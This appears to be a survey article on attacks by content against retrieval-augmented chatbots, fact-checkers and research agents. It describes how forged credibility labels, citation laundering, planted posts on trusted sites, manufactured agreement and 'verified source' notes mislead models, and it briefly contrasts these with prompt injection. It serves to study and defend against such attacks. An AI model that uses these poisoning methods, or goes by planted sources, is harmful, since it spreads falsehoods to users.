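# How Misleading Sources Exploit AI Systems That Weigh Evidence by Credibility

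## How AI systems weigh evidence by its source

An evidence-weighting system is a computer system that counts some evidence more than other evidence when it decides what to answer. Examples include search engines, chatbots that answer from web pages, and automated fact-checkers, which retrieve evidence about a claim and return a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Much of the weight given to evidence depends on its source, so a page from a health ministry usually counts for more than an anonymous post. The weight a system gives a source is called the source's credibility score. This score is an estimate of reliability and can be wrong, whether designers set it by hand, software learns it from data, or it is implicit in how a language model behaves.

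A misleading source is a document or site that supports a false conclusion and exploits the system's estimate of credibility. An attacker may have slipped a false claim into a respected site or made a worthless page look respectable. The attacker does not need to hide instructions to the AI system in the text. This is called an attack by content because the false information itself misleads the system. Where such a source can affect the system depends on how the system gets from documents to an answer.

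### From a claim to a verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work of a fact-checker into four steps. The system picks out a claim that is specific enough to check and important enough to be worth checking, searches for evidence, and classifies the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Some systems then write a justification. Research groups divide the process slightly differently. The CheckThat! lab, which sets shared tasks for researchers, also has systems look for an existing fact-check of the same claim. In 2026 it added a stage in which systems write a full fact-checking article with citations, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry for that stage. But the core sequence of claim, evidence and verdict goes back to early work and, according to *Context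 Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), still guides research.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a fact-checker built around a small language model. To check a claim, such as the paper's example that Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War, the model writes several search queries, each on some aspect of the claim. Software sends them to Google and collects the results (the public demonstration keeps only the top three). The model summarises what is relevant in each article and discards the articles that don't help. It then merges the summaries into one analysis, which weighs supporting against contradicting evidence and assesses how reliable and consistent the evidence is as a whole. If there are gaps, it searches again. Finally, it gives a verdict and an explanation.

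ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 76.4 per cent of 500 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. Without any evidence, the same model was right on 52.0 per cent. Retrieval therefore improves accuracy a lot, but it remains the weak part of most systems. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the documents that systems had found with documents that human annotators had marked as relevant, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

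### From a question to a cited answer

Chatbots that look things up mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which has a database, a retriever and a language model. The retriever ranks every document in the database by its similarity to the user's query and passes the top few to the language model, which uses them and the query to write the answer.

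Commercial versions usually add links. Google tells website owners that the AI answers in its search engine use RAG on top of the ordinary search ranking, and that the model also generates related queries to bring in more pages. The answer appears with clickable links to supporting pages, but a linked page may not fully support the answer. A 2023 study of generative search engines found that their citations fully supported only about half of the sentences they generated.

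A research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's Deep Research is one example. The agent breaks the user's open question into smaller ones, searches, reads, and uses what it has read to decide what to look for next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that these products are converging on a single loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. In the paper *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) also count memory among the main components, since an agent has to store and prune its intermediate findings over a long task. An agent often runs more than 20 searches for one task, according to *AgentIR* (2026).

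*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares RAG systems with research agents, which a single bad document can affect in different ways. A RAG system typically searches a curated collection for a question the user wrote. A research agent searches the open web with queries it writes itself, and the pages it reads influence its later queries, so a page can change what the agent searches for as well as supply a fact. The agent's output is also longer, so one wrong conclusion may appear among dozens of correct citations, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

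### Where credibility enters

A source's credibility can affect the result when software ranks documents, when the language model generates an answer, and when software combines the answers that different sources support.

Standard RAG ignores source credibility when ranking documents. As Hwang and colleagues point out, the retriever measures relevance, and a false document can be highly relevant. Web search engines also take the source into account. *A guide to Google Search ranking systems* describes systems that promote more authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones, as well as PageRank, which uses the links between pages. Most of this ranking is done page by page, but some signals apply to a whole site. Other designs add a reranking step that moves favoured types of source up the list.

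These methods mostly judge a page by signs of quality rather than by checking its claims. Google says in a blog post on information quality that search engines often cannot tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. They rely instead on signals, which are features that tend to go with quality, such as the number of good pages that link to a page. More than 10,000 human raters check samples of the results for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google uses their ratings to measure how well the ranking performs, but the ratings do not feed directly into it. Google gives extra weight to signs of expertise and trustworthiness for health, finance and civic information.

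Ranking is a crude form of weighting. A document below the cut-off has a weight of zero because the language model never receives it, and any system that searches through Google relies on Google's judgement of which documents rank high enough. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that ClaimCheck may summarise misleading pages, especially when a search engine ranks them highly.

The documents that survive the ranking go to the language model, where the score may be explicit or implicit. An explicit score is a number or label that people can read and change. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document as high, medium or low in credibility before giving it to the model, though models of the time made little use of the labels without special training. An implicit score is not written down, so researchers infer it from the model's behaviour. They may, for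 instance, give a model two conflicting statements attributed to different sources and record which one it repeats. In such tests, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals.

Most research agents rely on implicit weights. Luo and colleagues report that existing systems generally leave the model to assess credibility from its own impression of a source's authority, consistency and timeliness. Nobody can look up the score a site receives, and developers may learn of a bad preference only by watching the system work. For example, in a 2025 account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic's engineers reported that their early research agents kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding explicit rules about source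 quality to the agents' instructions helped to fix this, but the model still had to turn those rules into weights for particular pages.

To combine evidence from different sources, Hwang and colleagues split the database by source, have the language model answer separately from each source's documents, and take a weighted vote. Each candidate answer's score is the sum of the weights of the sources that support it, and the answer with the highest score wins. Suppose one source with weight 0.9 supports answer A, while sources with weights 0.4 and 0.3 support answer B. A wins by 0.9 to 0.7, although B would have won by two votes to one with equal weights. The system sets each source's weight by how often it agrees with the others.

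### Score, reliability and truth

A source's credibility score, its actual reliability and the truth of a particular claim are different things that are easy to confuse. The AI system assigns the score, while reliability is the share of the source's statements, on some range of subjects, that are correct. Whether a particular claim is true doesn't depend on which source published it.

A source's credibility score may not match its record of accuracy. An obscure specialist with an excellent record may have a very low score, while a well-known site scores highly despite a mediocre one. Hwang and colleagues object to scoring by reputation for this reason. Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true. If a source is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the system scores it at 0.95, about 50 of every 1,000 answers will be wrong, and the score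 doesn't show which ones.

Google justifies its approach by observing that sites which show authority and expertise on a topic are less likely to publish false or misleading information. This is a reasonable claim about averages, but how well it applies to a given page depends partly on what counts as a source. Hwang and colleagues let a source be anything from one social media account to an entire news site. A larger source groups more authors under the same score, even though only some of them earned it.

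### How much a source should count

For yes-or-no questions there is a precise rule. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should decide when its members want the same thing but differ in their ability to identify the right choice. Their answer is a weighted vote in which a member who is right with probability *p* has the weight

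*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The system adds up the weights of the sources that answer yes, subtracts the weights of those that answer no, and answers yes if the total is positive. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) still uses this rule to combine the votes of several AI experts.

The formula follows from ordinary probability. If yes and no start out equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose a source with *p* = 0.95 then answers yes. It would do so 95 times in 100 if yes were correct and 5 times in 100 if no were correct, so the odds of yes become 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Each further source multiplies the odds by its own ratio if it answers yes and divides them by that ratio if it answers no. Taking logarithms turns these steps into addition and subtraction, which makes the calculation a weighted vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves that under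 the rule's assumptions no other way of deciding makes fewer errors.

With natural logarithms, the weights come out as follows.

| Probability of being right | Weight | Sources at 0.6 needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 12 |

A source at 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and gets no weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and the system should lean towards the opposite of what the source reports. The weights rise steeply as *p* approaches 1. One source at 0.95 narrowly outweighs seven at 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.84. If it reports yes and the seven report no, the probability of yes is about 53 per cent. An eighth source at 0.6 reporting no would change the system's answer to no.

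All of this rests on assumptions that real sources often break.

- The sources err independently. Once the correct answer is fixed, a mistake by one source must not make a mistake by another more likely. If seven sites at 0.6 all copied the same news agency report, they deserve 0.41 between them, and a system that counts them separately gives them 2.84. Corroboration, or support for a claim from several sources, is strong evidence only when this condition holds.
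- The system knows *p*. In practice it has an estimate, and near the top of the scale small errors are costly. A source that has answered ten test questions correctly has an estimated *p* of 1, which gives it an infinite weight. For thin records Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated *p* minus one half. The price is that it cannot make full use of a single outstanding source.
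- Each source is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. Imagine a source that confirms 99 per cent of true claims but rejects only 60 per cent of false ones. Its yes is worth about 0.91 and its no about 4.09, so a single weight misstates both.
- Yes and no start out equally likely. Otherwise the system has to add the logarithm of the starting odds to the total. In the claims on which Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck, 61.0 per cent were refuted and 24.4 per cent supported. Leaving the other verdicts aside, a fact-checker would start such a claim at −0.92, which is more than two supporting sources at 0.6 can make up.

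Real systems don't always use weights that follow the formula. Hwang and colleagues, for example, use weights that increase linearly with estimated reliability. The formula is still a useful standard because it shows how large a difference in weight a genuine difference in reliability can justify.

Giving one source much more weight than the others can be justified as long as the errors are accidental. If one source is right 95 per cent of the time, seven others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all err at random, a plain majority vote with a coin toss for ties gets about 79 per cent of questions right. The weighted vote gets 95 per cent right because the strongest source always decides the outcome. Weaker sources can still overrule a stronger one under this rule. With one source at 80 per cent accuracy and two at 70 per cent, the two weaker sources prevail when they agree, and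 the group is right about 83 per cent of the time, which is better than any of its members.

Weighting works here because the most accurate sources get the most influence and their errors fall on questions at random. The strongest source's 0.95 is an average over questions that nobody selected. If someone picks one question and plants a false answer in that source, its probability of being right about that question is no longer 0.95, but its vote still has a weight of 2.94.

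## What an attacker gains from a high credibility score

Planting a false answer in a trusted source is an attack on how the system weights evidence. It needs a false claim, a source the system rates highly, and a rule that gives highly rated sources more influence over the answer. A false claim on a page with almost no weight has almost no effect. If the system ignores who published a document, as standard RAG does when it ranks documents, a good reputation gives the attacker no advantage.

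A tester can check whether credibility made the difference in a particular case by changing only the text's apparent source and seeing whether the answer changes. If a chatbot repeats a false claim just as readily from an anonymous page, the attacker has exploited the document's relevance or the model's general tendency to accept claims, and a higher credibility score would not have helped the attacker.

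### What the attacker wants, can write and knows

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In the threat model of *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of attacks on RAG, the attacker picks some questions and a wrong answer to each, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The attacker then adds poisoned documents, written or altered so that a system will retrieve and rely on them. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call this a targeted attack and distinguish it from attempts to make a system less reliable across many questions. The usual measure of a targeted attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted.

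Many attackers just want to sell something. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants an AI agent to recommend a particular product or service. In the paper's strongest type of attack, 15.0 per cent of the attempts that failed to win a recommendation still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

Most studies let the attacker add documents but not read, change or delete the existing ones. Whether a real attacker can add documents depends on the system. *ToxicRAG* (2026) gives its attacker one new document per question and leaves open which real systems would allow it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that adding documents to private or curated collections is often unrealistic. Their attacker needs only to post a Reddit comment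 or edit a Wikipedia page. Chen and colleagues' attacker publishes web pages but controls no government, university or Wikipedia pages. They assume that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages, so their success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a page to rank.

A black-box attacker sees at most a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker knows its internal parameters. Designers can't rely on attackers not knowing how a system works. *PoisonedRAG* cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. The paper's black-box attacker could not send the system a question, yet reached an attack success rate of 97 per cent on one dataset by adding five documents per question to about 2.7 million clean texts.

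According to *PoisonedRAG*, a poisoned document works only if the system retrieves it and it leads the language model to the wrong answer. If the system weights evidence by credibility, the document also needs enough weight to overcome the honest evidence. The attacker therefore wants to know which sources the system favours, and this may be easy to discover. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker types questions into a search engine and notes which editable pages keep appearing.

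### How it differs from prompt injection and honest error

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks on language models by how the harmful text arrives and what it contains. In a direct attack the user types the text, and in an indirect attack someone else puts it in a document for the system to find.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Classic prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
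| Malicious data | Persuasive prompts | Attacks by content |

Misleading sources belong in the bottom right-hand corner. Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One includes an instruction for the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other promises a 90 per cent refund after three days. It contains no instruction and is malicious only if the promise is false.

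A defence that filters out hidden commands would miss the second advertisement, because it contains none. Chen and colleagues tested 13 language models as search agents, hiding either commands to the agent or false evidence in parts of a web page that software reads but people don't see. Commands succeeded in 0.3 per cent of trials on average, and false evidence in 2.4 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2.3 and 18.2 per cent. Most models resisted both, but those that failed were more susceptible to false evidence.

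A source can also mislead without an attacker. Schlichtkrull distinguishes four levels of intent: accidental falsehoods (such as rumours), satire, disinformation meant to fool people, and "botbait" meant to fool AI agents, such as a fake eBay listing that warns human shoppers not to buy but is meant to trick bots into buying. A planted falsehood can read exactly like an honest mistake, but an attacker concentrates falsehoods on the question that matters to them, while honest errors are scattered over many questions.

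### How much a planted document is worth

Suppose a system assigns a reliability of 0.95 to every document labelled "peer-reviewed", and this figure is accurate for ordinary questions. On one question, an attacker has planted 20 per cent of the documents that carry the label, and the planted ones always assert the attacker's false answer. The other 80 per cent are still right 95 per cent of the time. A labelled document is therefore right only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of the time on this question.

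Under the log-odds rule, the proper weight falls from 2.94 to log(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.15. A system that keeps the old weight treats labelled documents as wrong 5% of the time when they are wrong 24% of the time, so it is overconfident where the attacker is active. The table shows the effect of planting other shares.

| Labelled documents that are planted | Labelled documents that are right | Proper weight | Sources at 0.6 needed to outvote one |
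|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 8 |
| 2% | 93.1% | 2.60 | 7 |
| 5% | 90.3% | 2.23 | 6 |
| 10% | 85.5% | 1.77 | 5 |
| 20% | 76% | 1.15 | 3 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 | – |

When 20 per cent of labelled documents are planted, three ordinary sources should be enough to outvote a labelled document, but the system still requires eight. The same share of planted documents would lower the proper weight of a label rated 0.6 by only 0.49, compared with 1.79 for the label in this example. The attacker therefore gains the most undeserved influence from the highest-rated label.

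Checking the label's accuracy on a random sample of questions would hardly reveal the problem. If attackers target one question in 1,000 in this way, the label's overall accuracy drops from 95 per cent to 94.98 per cent.

The figure of 1.15 assumes that planted documents assert whatever is false. A seller, however, would plant documents that recommend the product whether or not it works. A labelled document that advises against the product therefore keeps its full weight of 2.94, because the seller would never plant one, while a labelled document that recommends it should get only 1.39. If there are signs of a promotional campaign, a system has reason to discount only the answer that the campaign favours.

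### An experiment with source labels

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simpler rule, which multiplies a document's similarity to the query by a fixed number, called a prior, for its type of source:

score = similarity × prior.

The researchers set the prior by judgement, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government documents, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They assembled 120 health documents, including ten written to mislead, and ran ten queries on topics such as vaccine safety. For each query, the system took the most similar documents, reranked them with the formula and kept the top five.

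Reranking raised precision at 5, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, from 0.48 to 0.72. But the share that were misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. The results improved on four queries, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. With so few queries, the small drop could be due to chance.

This was also an easy test, since the misleading documents had honest labels with low priors. Reranking can still help such a document if its harmless competitors have even lower priors. For example, a misleading user-generated post with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.28 and overtakes a harmless AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80, which scores 0.24.

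Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also compared honestly labelled misleading documents with ones whose credibility labels were falsely raised. They say the falsely labelled documents were harder to suppress but give no rates, and they list a fuller test of forged labels as future work. The formula still shows what an attacker could gain by forging a label.

| Document | Similarity | Score with weighting |
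|---|---|---|
| Misleading page, honestly labelled AI-generated | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| The same page, falsely labelled peer-reviewed | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Genuine article from established news | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Genuine peer-reviewed study | 0.85 | 0.81 |

By similarity alone, the news article ranks above the misleading page, 0.90 to 0.80. Credibility weighting widens the gap if both are labeled honestly. With a forged label, the page ranks first, and no news article could outrank it, because even one with a similarity of 1 would score only 0.75. The forged label gives no advantage over genuine peer-reviewed studies, which have the same prior, so it is most useful on questions that few such studies address.

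Narrowing the gap between the priors would limit the damage, but it would also remove much of the benefit. On four queries set aside for this purpose, priors that differed by at most 0.25 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55. The original priors, with a gap of 0.65 between highest and lowest, raised it to 0.80.

### Three routes to a high score

An attacker can make a document imitate credible ones, use the credibility of a trusted site or citation, or manufacture agreement between sources.

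An attacker can imitate the features that a system associates with reliability. In Chen and colleagues' version, a planted page with a plausible web address, academic formatting and invented credentials succeeded in 14.2 per cent of trials on average. The style that looks most credible to a model may not be the one a person would expect. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 on misleading passages rewritten in three styles. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for formal passages full of citations and 36.9 per cent for passages written as rumours.

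An attacker who posts on a trusted site doesn't need to imitate one. A system that scores whole sites gives a comment on a well-known forum the forum's score. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes a related attack called citation laundering, in which the attacker writes a document that leads a language model to give a false answer and credit it to a different, trusted source that does not support it. In Guo's tests, the share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%, even though the documents still included the correct evidence. The attack also exploits the reader's trust, since a reader who recognises the cited source may not open it.

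Manufactured agreement can work even if no single page has a high score. Under the log-odds rule, eight planted pages at 0.6 outweigh one honest source at 0.95. Chen and colleagues planted three pages that appeared to come from different kinds of source and to agree independently. This succeeded in an average of 24.8 per cent of trials. When they combined the routes by planting an official-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both, the average rose to 37.2 per cent. Results varied widely between models. Across all the attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the recommendation the attacker wanted, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in 31.4 per cent of trials.

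### Borderline cases

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, which psychologists call paltering. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, had a language model write single sentences that drew on the original evidence but cast doubt on one step in the reasoning. In one case, some code had a security flaw, and the added sentence pointed out that a different operation in the code was safe. The model under attack changed its correct verdict to "safe" and reported 98 per cent confidence.

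With up to ten attempts per question, such sentences overturned 54.9 per cent of the correct answers of commercial models and 80.0 per cent of those of models with public parameters. Attackers succeeded less often when they had to choose one sentence without testing it, and on medical questions the rate for the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 59.6 to 36.6 per cent. The sentences were meant to be truthful, but automated judges found invented facts in 2.6 to 11.9 per cent of them, depending on the test.

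A true but one-sided report is a misleading source if it supports a false conclusion. That conclusion is the false claim in the attack, even if the report never states it. A source's record of printing true sentences does not protect against this. A report that leads to a correct conclusion or a judgment of taste does not meet the definition, however slanted it is.

A retracted paper, one a journal has withdrawn, can keep a credibility score it no longer deserves. The reranking formula would still give it a prior of 0.95 unless someone changed the label. Language models often miss retractions too. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted papers, and the models described 82 to 88 per cent of them as not retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which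 ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

A retracted paper is a misleading source if its conclusion is false and the system trusts it. It isn't necessarily an attack, because the authors may have made an honest mistake. It becomes part of an attack when someone who knows about the retraction uses the paper to support the false conclusion. A retracted paper's conclusion may still be true, since a journal may retract a paper over missing ethical approval.

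Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, after picking up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke's author wasn't trying to fool anyone, so this was not an attack. The joke still counts as a misleading source if Reddit's standing helped get it into the answer. If the system used it only because it was the closest match to an unusual question, the fault lay with the system, which treated relevance as truth. The published answer alone doesn't show which happened. To find out, someone would have to move the same words to an obscure site and see whether the system still used them.

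### Does weighting make attacks worse?

The case against weighting by credibility runs as follows.

1. The system lets highly rated sources count for more than others.
2. An attacker can obtain a high rating for less than it would cost to be reliable.
3. The attacker chooses which question to target and where to place the falsehood, and will choose the place that gives the most influence for the money.
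4. The system does not lower the source's weight on the targeted question.
5. On that question, therefore, the system is more likely to be wrong than one that counts all sources equally.

Premise 1 only describes weighting. Premise 4 is true of any system with fixed scores, such as the reranking formula. Premise 3 is reasonable if the attacker can learn which sources the system scores highly. Premise 2 is weak because some high ratings are far harder to get than others. Forging a label that publishers fill in themselves takes no effort, whereas taking over a health ministry's website is difficult and illegal.

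Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion applies only to targeted questions. In the earlier example, one source has a score of 0.95 and seven have 0.6. If an attacker controls the strong source, the weighted vote is always wrong, while a plain majority vote is still right about 57 per cent of the time. Without an attack, the weighted vote is right 95 per cent of the time and the majority vote about 79 per cent. The weighted system therefore gives more correct answers overall unless attackers corrupt the strong source on more than about 22 per cent of questions. A designer who cares about average accuracy may still prefer weighting, but it leaves a patient whose question is targeted worse off.

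Defenders of weighting also reply that it makes attacks harder. If every page counts equally, an attacker can win by publishing enough worthless pages. How much harder weighting makes an attack depends on which sources support the truth. The table shows this for planted pages rated either 0.6 ("ordinary") or 0.95 ("high-rated").

| Honest evidence | Pages needed with equal weights | Pages needed with credibility weights |
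|---|---|---|
| One source at 0.95 | 2 ordinary | 8 ordinary, or 1 high-rated and 1 ordinary |
| Seven sources at 0.6 | 8 ordinary | 8 ordinary, or 1 high-rated |

Weighting makes the attack more expensive when a highly rated source supports the truth, as long as a highly rated page costs more than an ordinary one. If only ordinary sources support the truth, weighting never makes the attack more expensive, and it makes the attack cheaper if one highly rated page costs less than eight ordinary ones. The argument against weighting is therefore strongest for subjects that authoritative sources have not covered, such as a new product, a local business or this morning's news.

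Zhan and colleagues call a similar trade-off a "grounding paradox": an agent that defers to outside sources invents fewer facts but is easier to deceive through those sources. How bad the trade-off is depends on what attackers must pay, which is sometimes little. Chen and colleagues point out that commercial services that help pages get into AI answers have made placement cheaper, and that an attacker can manufacture agreement by adding more pages, without using a respected site. The eight ordinary pages in the table may therefore cost little. A comment on a trusted forum can be free, and if the system gives the comment the forum's score, the attacker gets a high-rated page for the price of an ordinary one.

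## How far language models defer to authoritative sources

Most chatbots and research agents have no table of source scores, so once they retrieve a page, its publisher's reputation helps an attacker only if the language model itself gives more weight to respected sources.

Early evidence suggested that models paid little attention to signs of authority. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined which real web pages swayed the models of the time when pages disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Relevance to the question mattered a great deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people find important, made little difference. But a page can have references and a neutral tone regardless of who publishes it. Later experiments that kept the claim fixed and changed only the named source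 found large effects.

### Conflicting facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on questions designed to be answerable only by choosing between sources. The questions concerned 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities, so no model could know the answers from its training. Changing one attribute at a time, such as a person's nationality or an organisation's headquarters, gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals with common names, and social media users with random handles. Each model received both descriptions as plain tables and had to pick one of two answers. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so every pair appeared in both orders.

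The measure of source preference is the change in the model's answer once the sources have names:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.75 when A comes from a government agency and B from a private individual. The preference for the agency is 0.20, or 20 points. Subtracting the first probability removes anything else that drew the model to A.

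All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. They also agreed closely on how to rank sources, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, while a person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

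The order of the preferences was more consistent than their size. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred a government agency to an unnamed source by 29.6 points. If the model starts at 50 per cent, that takes it to about 80 per cent, the weight the log-odds rule would give a source that is right four times in five. It preferred a government agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points, so having a named source made much more difference than which source it was.

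Developers can't reliably find these hidden weights by asking the models. When the researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, the models mostly stated a stronger version of the preference they had already shown. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant in the opposite direction.

Eleven of the 13 models kept the same ranking of sources when they were also given the option "Can't be answered", so the preferences were not just a product of forcing a choice. A cautious model would choose that option, because the evidence could not settle the questions. With no sources named, though, seven of the models gave it an average probability below 3 per cent.

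### Repetition can outweigh authority

The same researchers then gave the models conflicting accounts from a government agency and from social media users. They added different kinds of support to the users' account and measured how far each one shifted the models' preference.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a separate copy of the table for each | 33.9 points |
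| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once under the names of two users, the models still preferred the government's version. Yet a second user's agreement may deserve some extra weight, while a repeated copy from the same user deserves none. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. An attacker who can repeat a claim may therefore not need a reputable source, which is one reason why false agreement across web pages works.

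Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B on prompts in which one table appeared twice, rewarding it for matching the probabilities the original model gave when each table appeared once. The sources in the training prompts were newspapers and private individuals. The test prompts used government agencies and social media users instead, and added an instruction to consider credibility.

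In the original model, repeating an unattributed claim shifted the answer by 45.9 points, outweighing the 29.6-point preference for a government agency. Training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent, to 9.55 points, and preserved 72.5 per cent of the preference for the agency, or 21.5 points. The trained model therefore favoured the agency by about 12 points on average, even against a repeated claim. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 per cent and the small preference for government grew.

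This is good evidence that training can separate credibility from repetition, but it comes from testing one small model on exact copies. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked equally well in their test. On the web, copies are often worded differently, which makes them harder to find.

### Overturning answers that a model knows

Tests with fictional facts show how a model chooses between conflicting claims. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) instead tested whether a source could make a model abandon a correct answer. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and recorded which ones each model answered correctly. They then added a one-line note attributing the wrong answer to a "verified source", without naming the source or explaining who had verified it. They counted a flip whenever a model changed a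 correct answer to the wrong one.

| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. OLMo-3.1 did no better than a coin toss without the note, so its flip rate is little evidence of how often the note overrode knowledge. The evidence is clearer for Grok-4.20. If its wrong answers, 9.4 per cent of the total, were unlucky guesses between two options, a similar number of lucky guesses would make up about a tenth of its correct answers. Most of its flips must therefore have overridden knowledge.

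The authority of the wording also mattered. In all five open-weight models, a tentative suggestion from "one source" changed the fewest answers, and a source described as verified changed the most. Gemma-4 gave about 13 per cent wrong answers after the tentative note, 21 per cent after a confident note with no source, and 66 to 67 per cent after notes that claimed verification without supporting it.

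Kumar and Chopra think Gemini-3.1-Pro's resistance is real, since the same notes swayed the seven other models. They could score only 77 per cent of its answers, against more than 90 per cent for the others, and do not know why it differed. Google's other models may not share this resistance, since Gemini 3 Flash often gave the attacker's recommendation in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Levels of expertise

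The effect of an endorsement on a model's answer can depend on the endorser's qualifications. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question had nine versions: one with no endorsement, four in which people of increasing rank endorsed the correct answer, and four in which the same people endorsed a wrong one. The table shows the results on medical questions for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3 per cent of them correctly with no endorsement.

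| Person endorsing an answer | Effect if the answer is correct | Effect if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

An endorsement's influence rises with the endorser's rank, but not in proportion to any likely difference in knowledge. A physician's endorsement of the correct answer helped more than three times as much as a chief resident's, even though a chief resident is already a doctor. A first-year student's endorsement of the correct answer made the model less likely to choose it, as it did in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. This would make sense only if first-year students did worse than random guessing.

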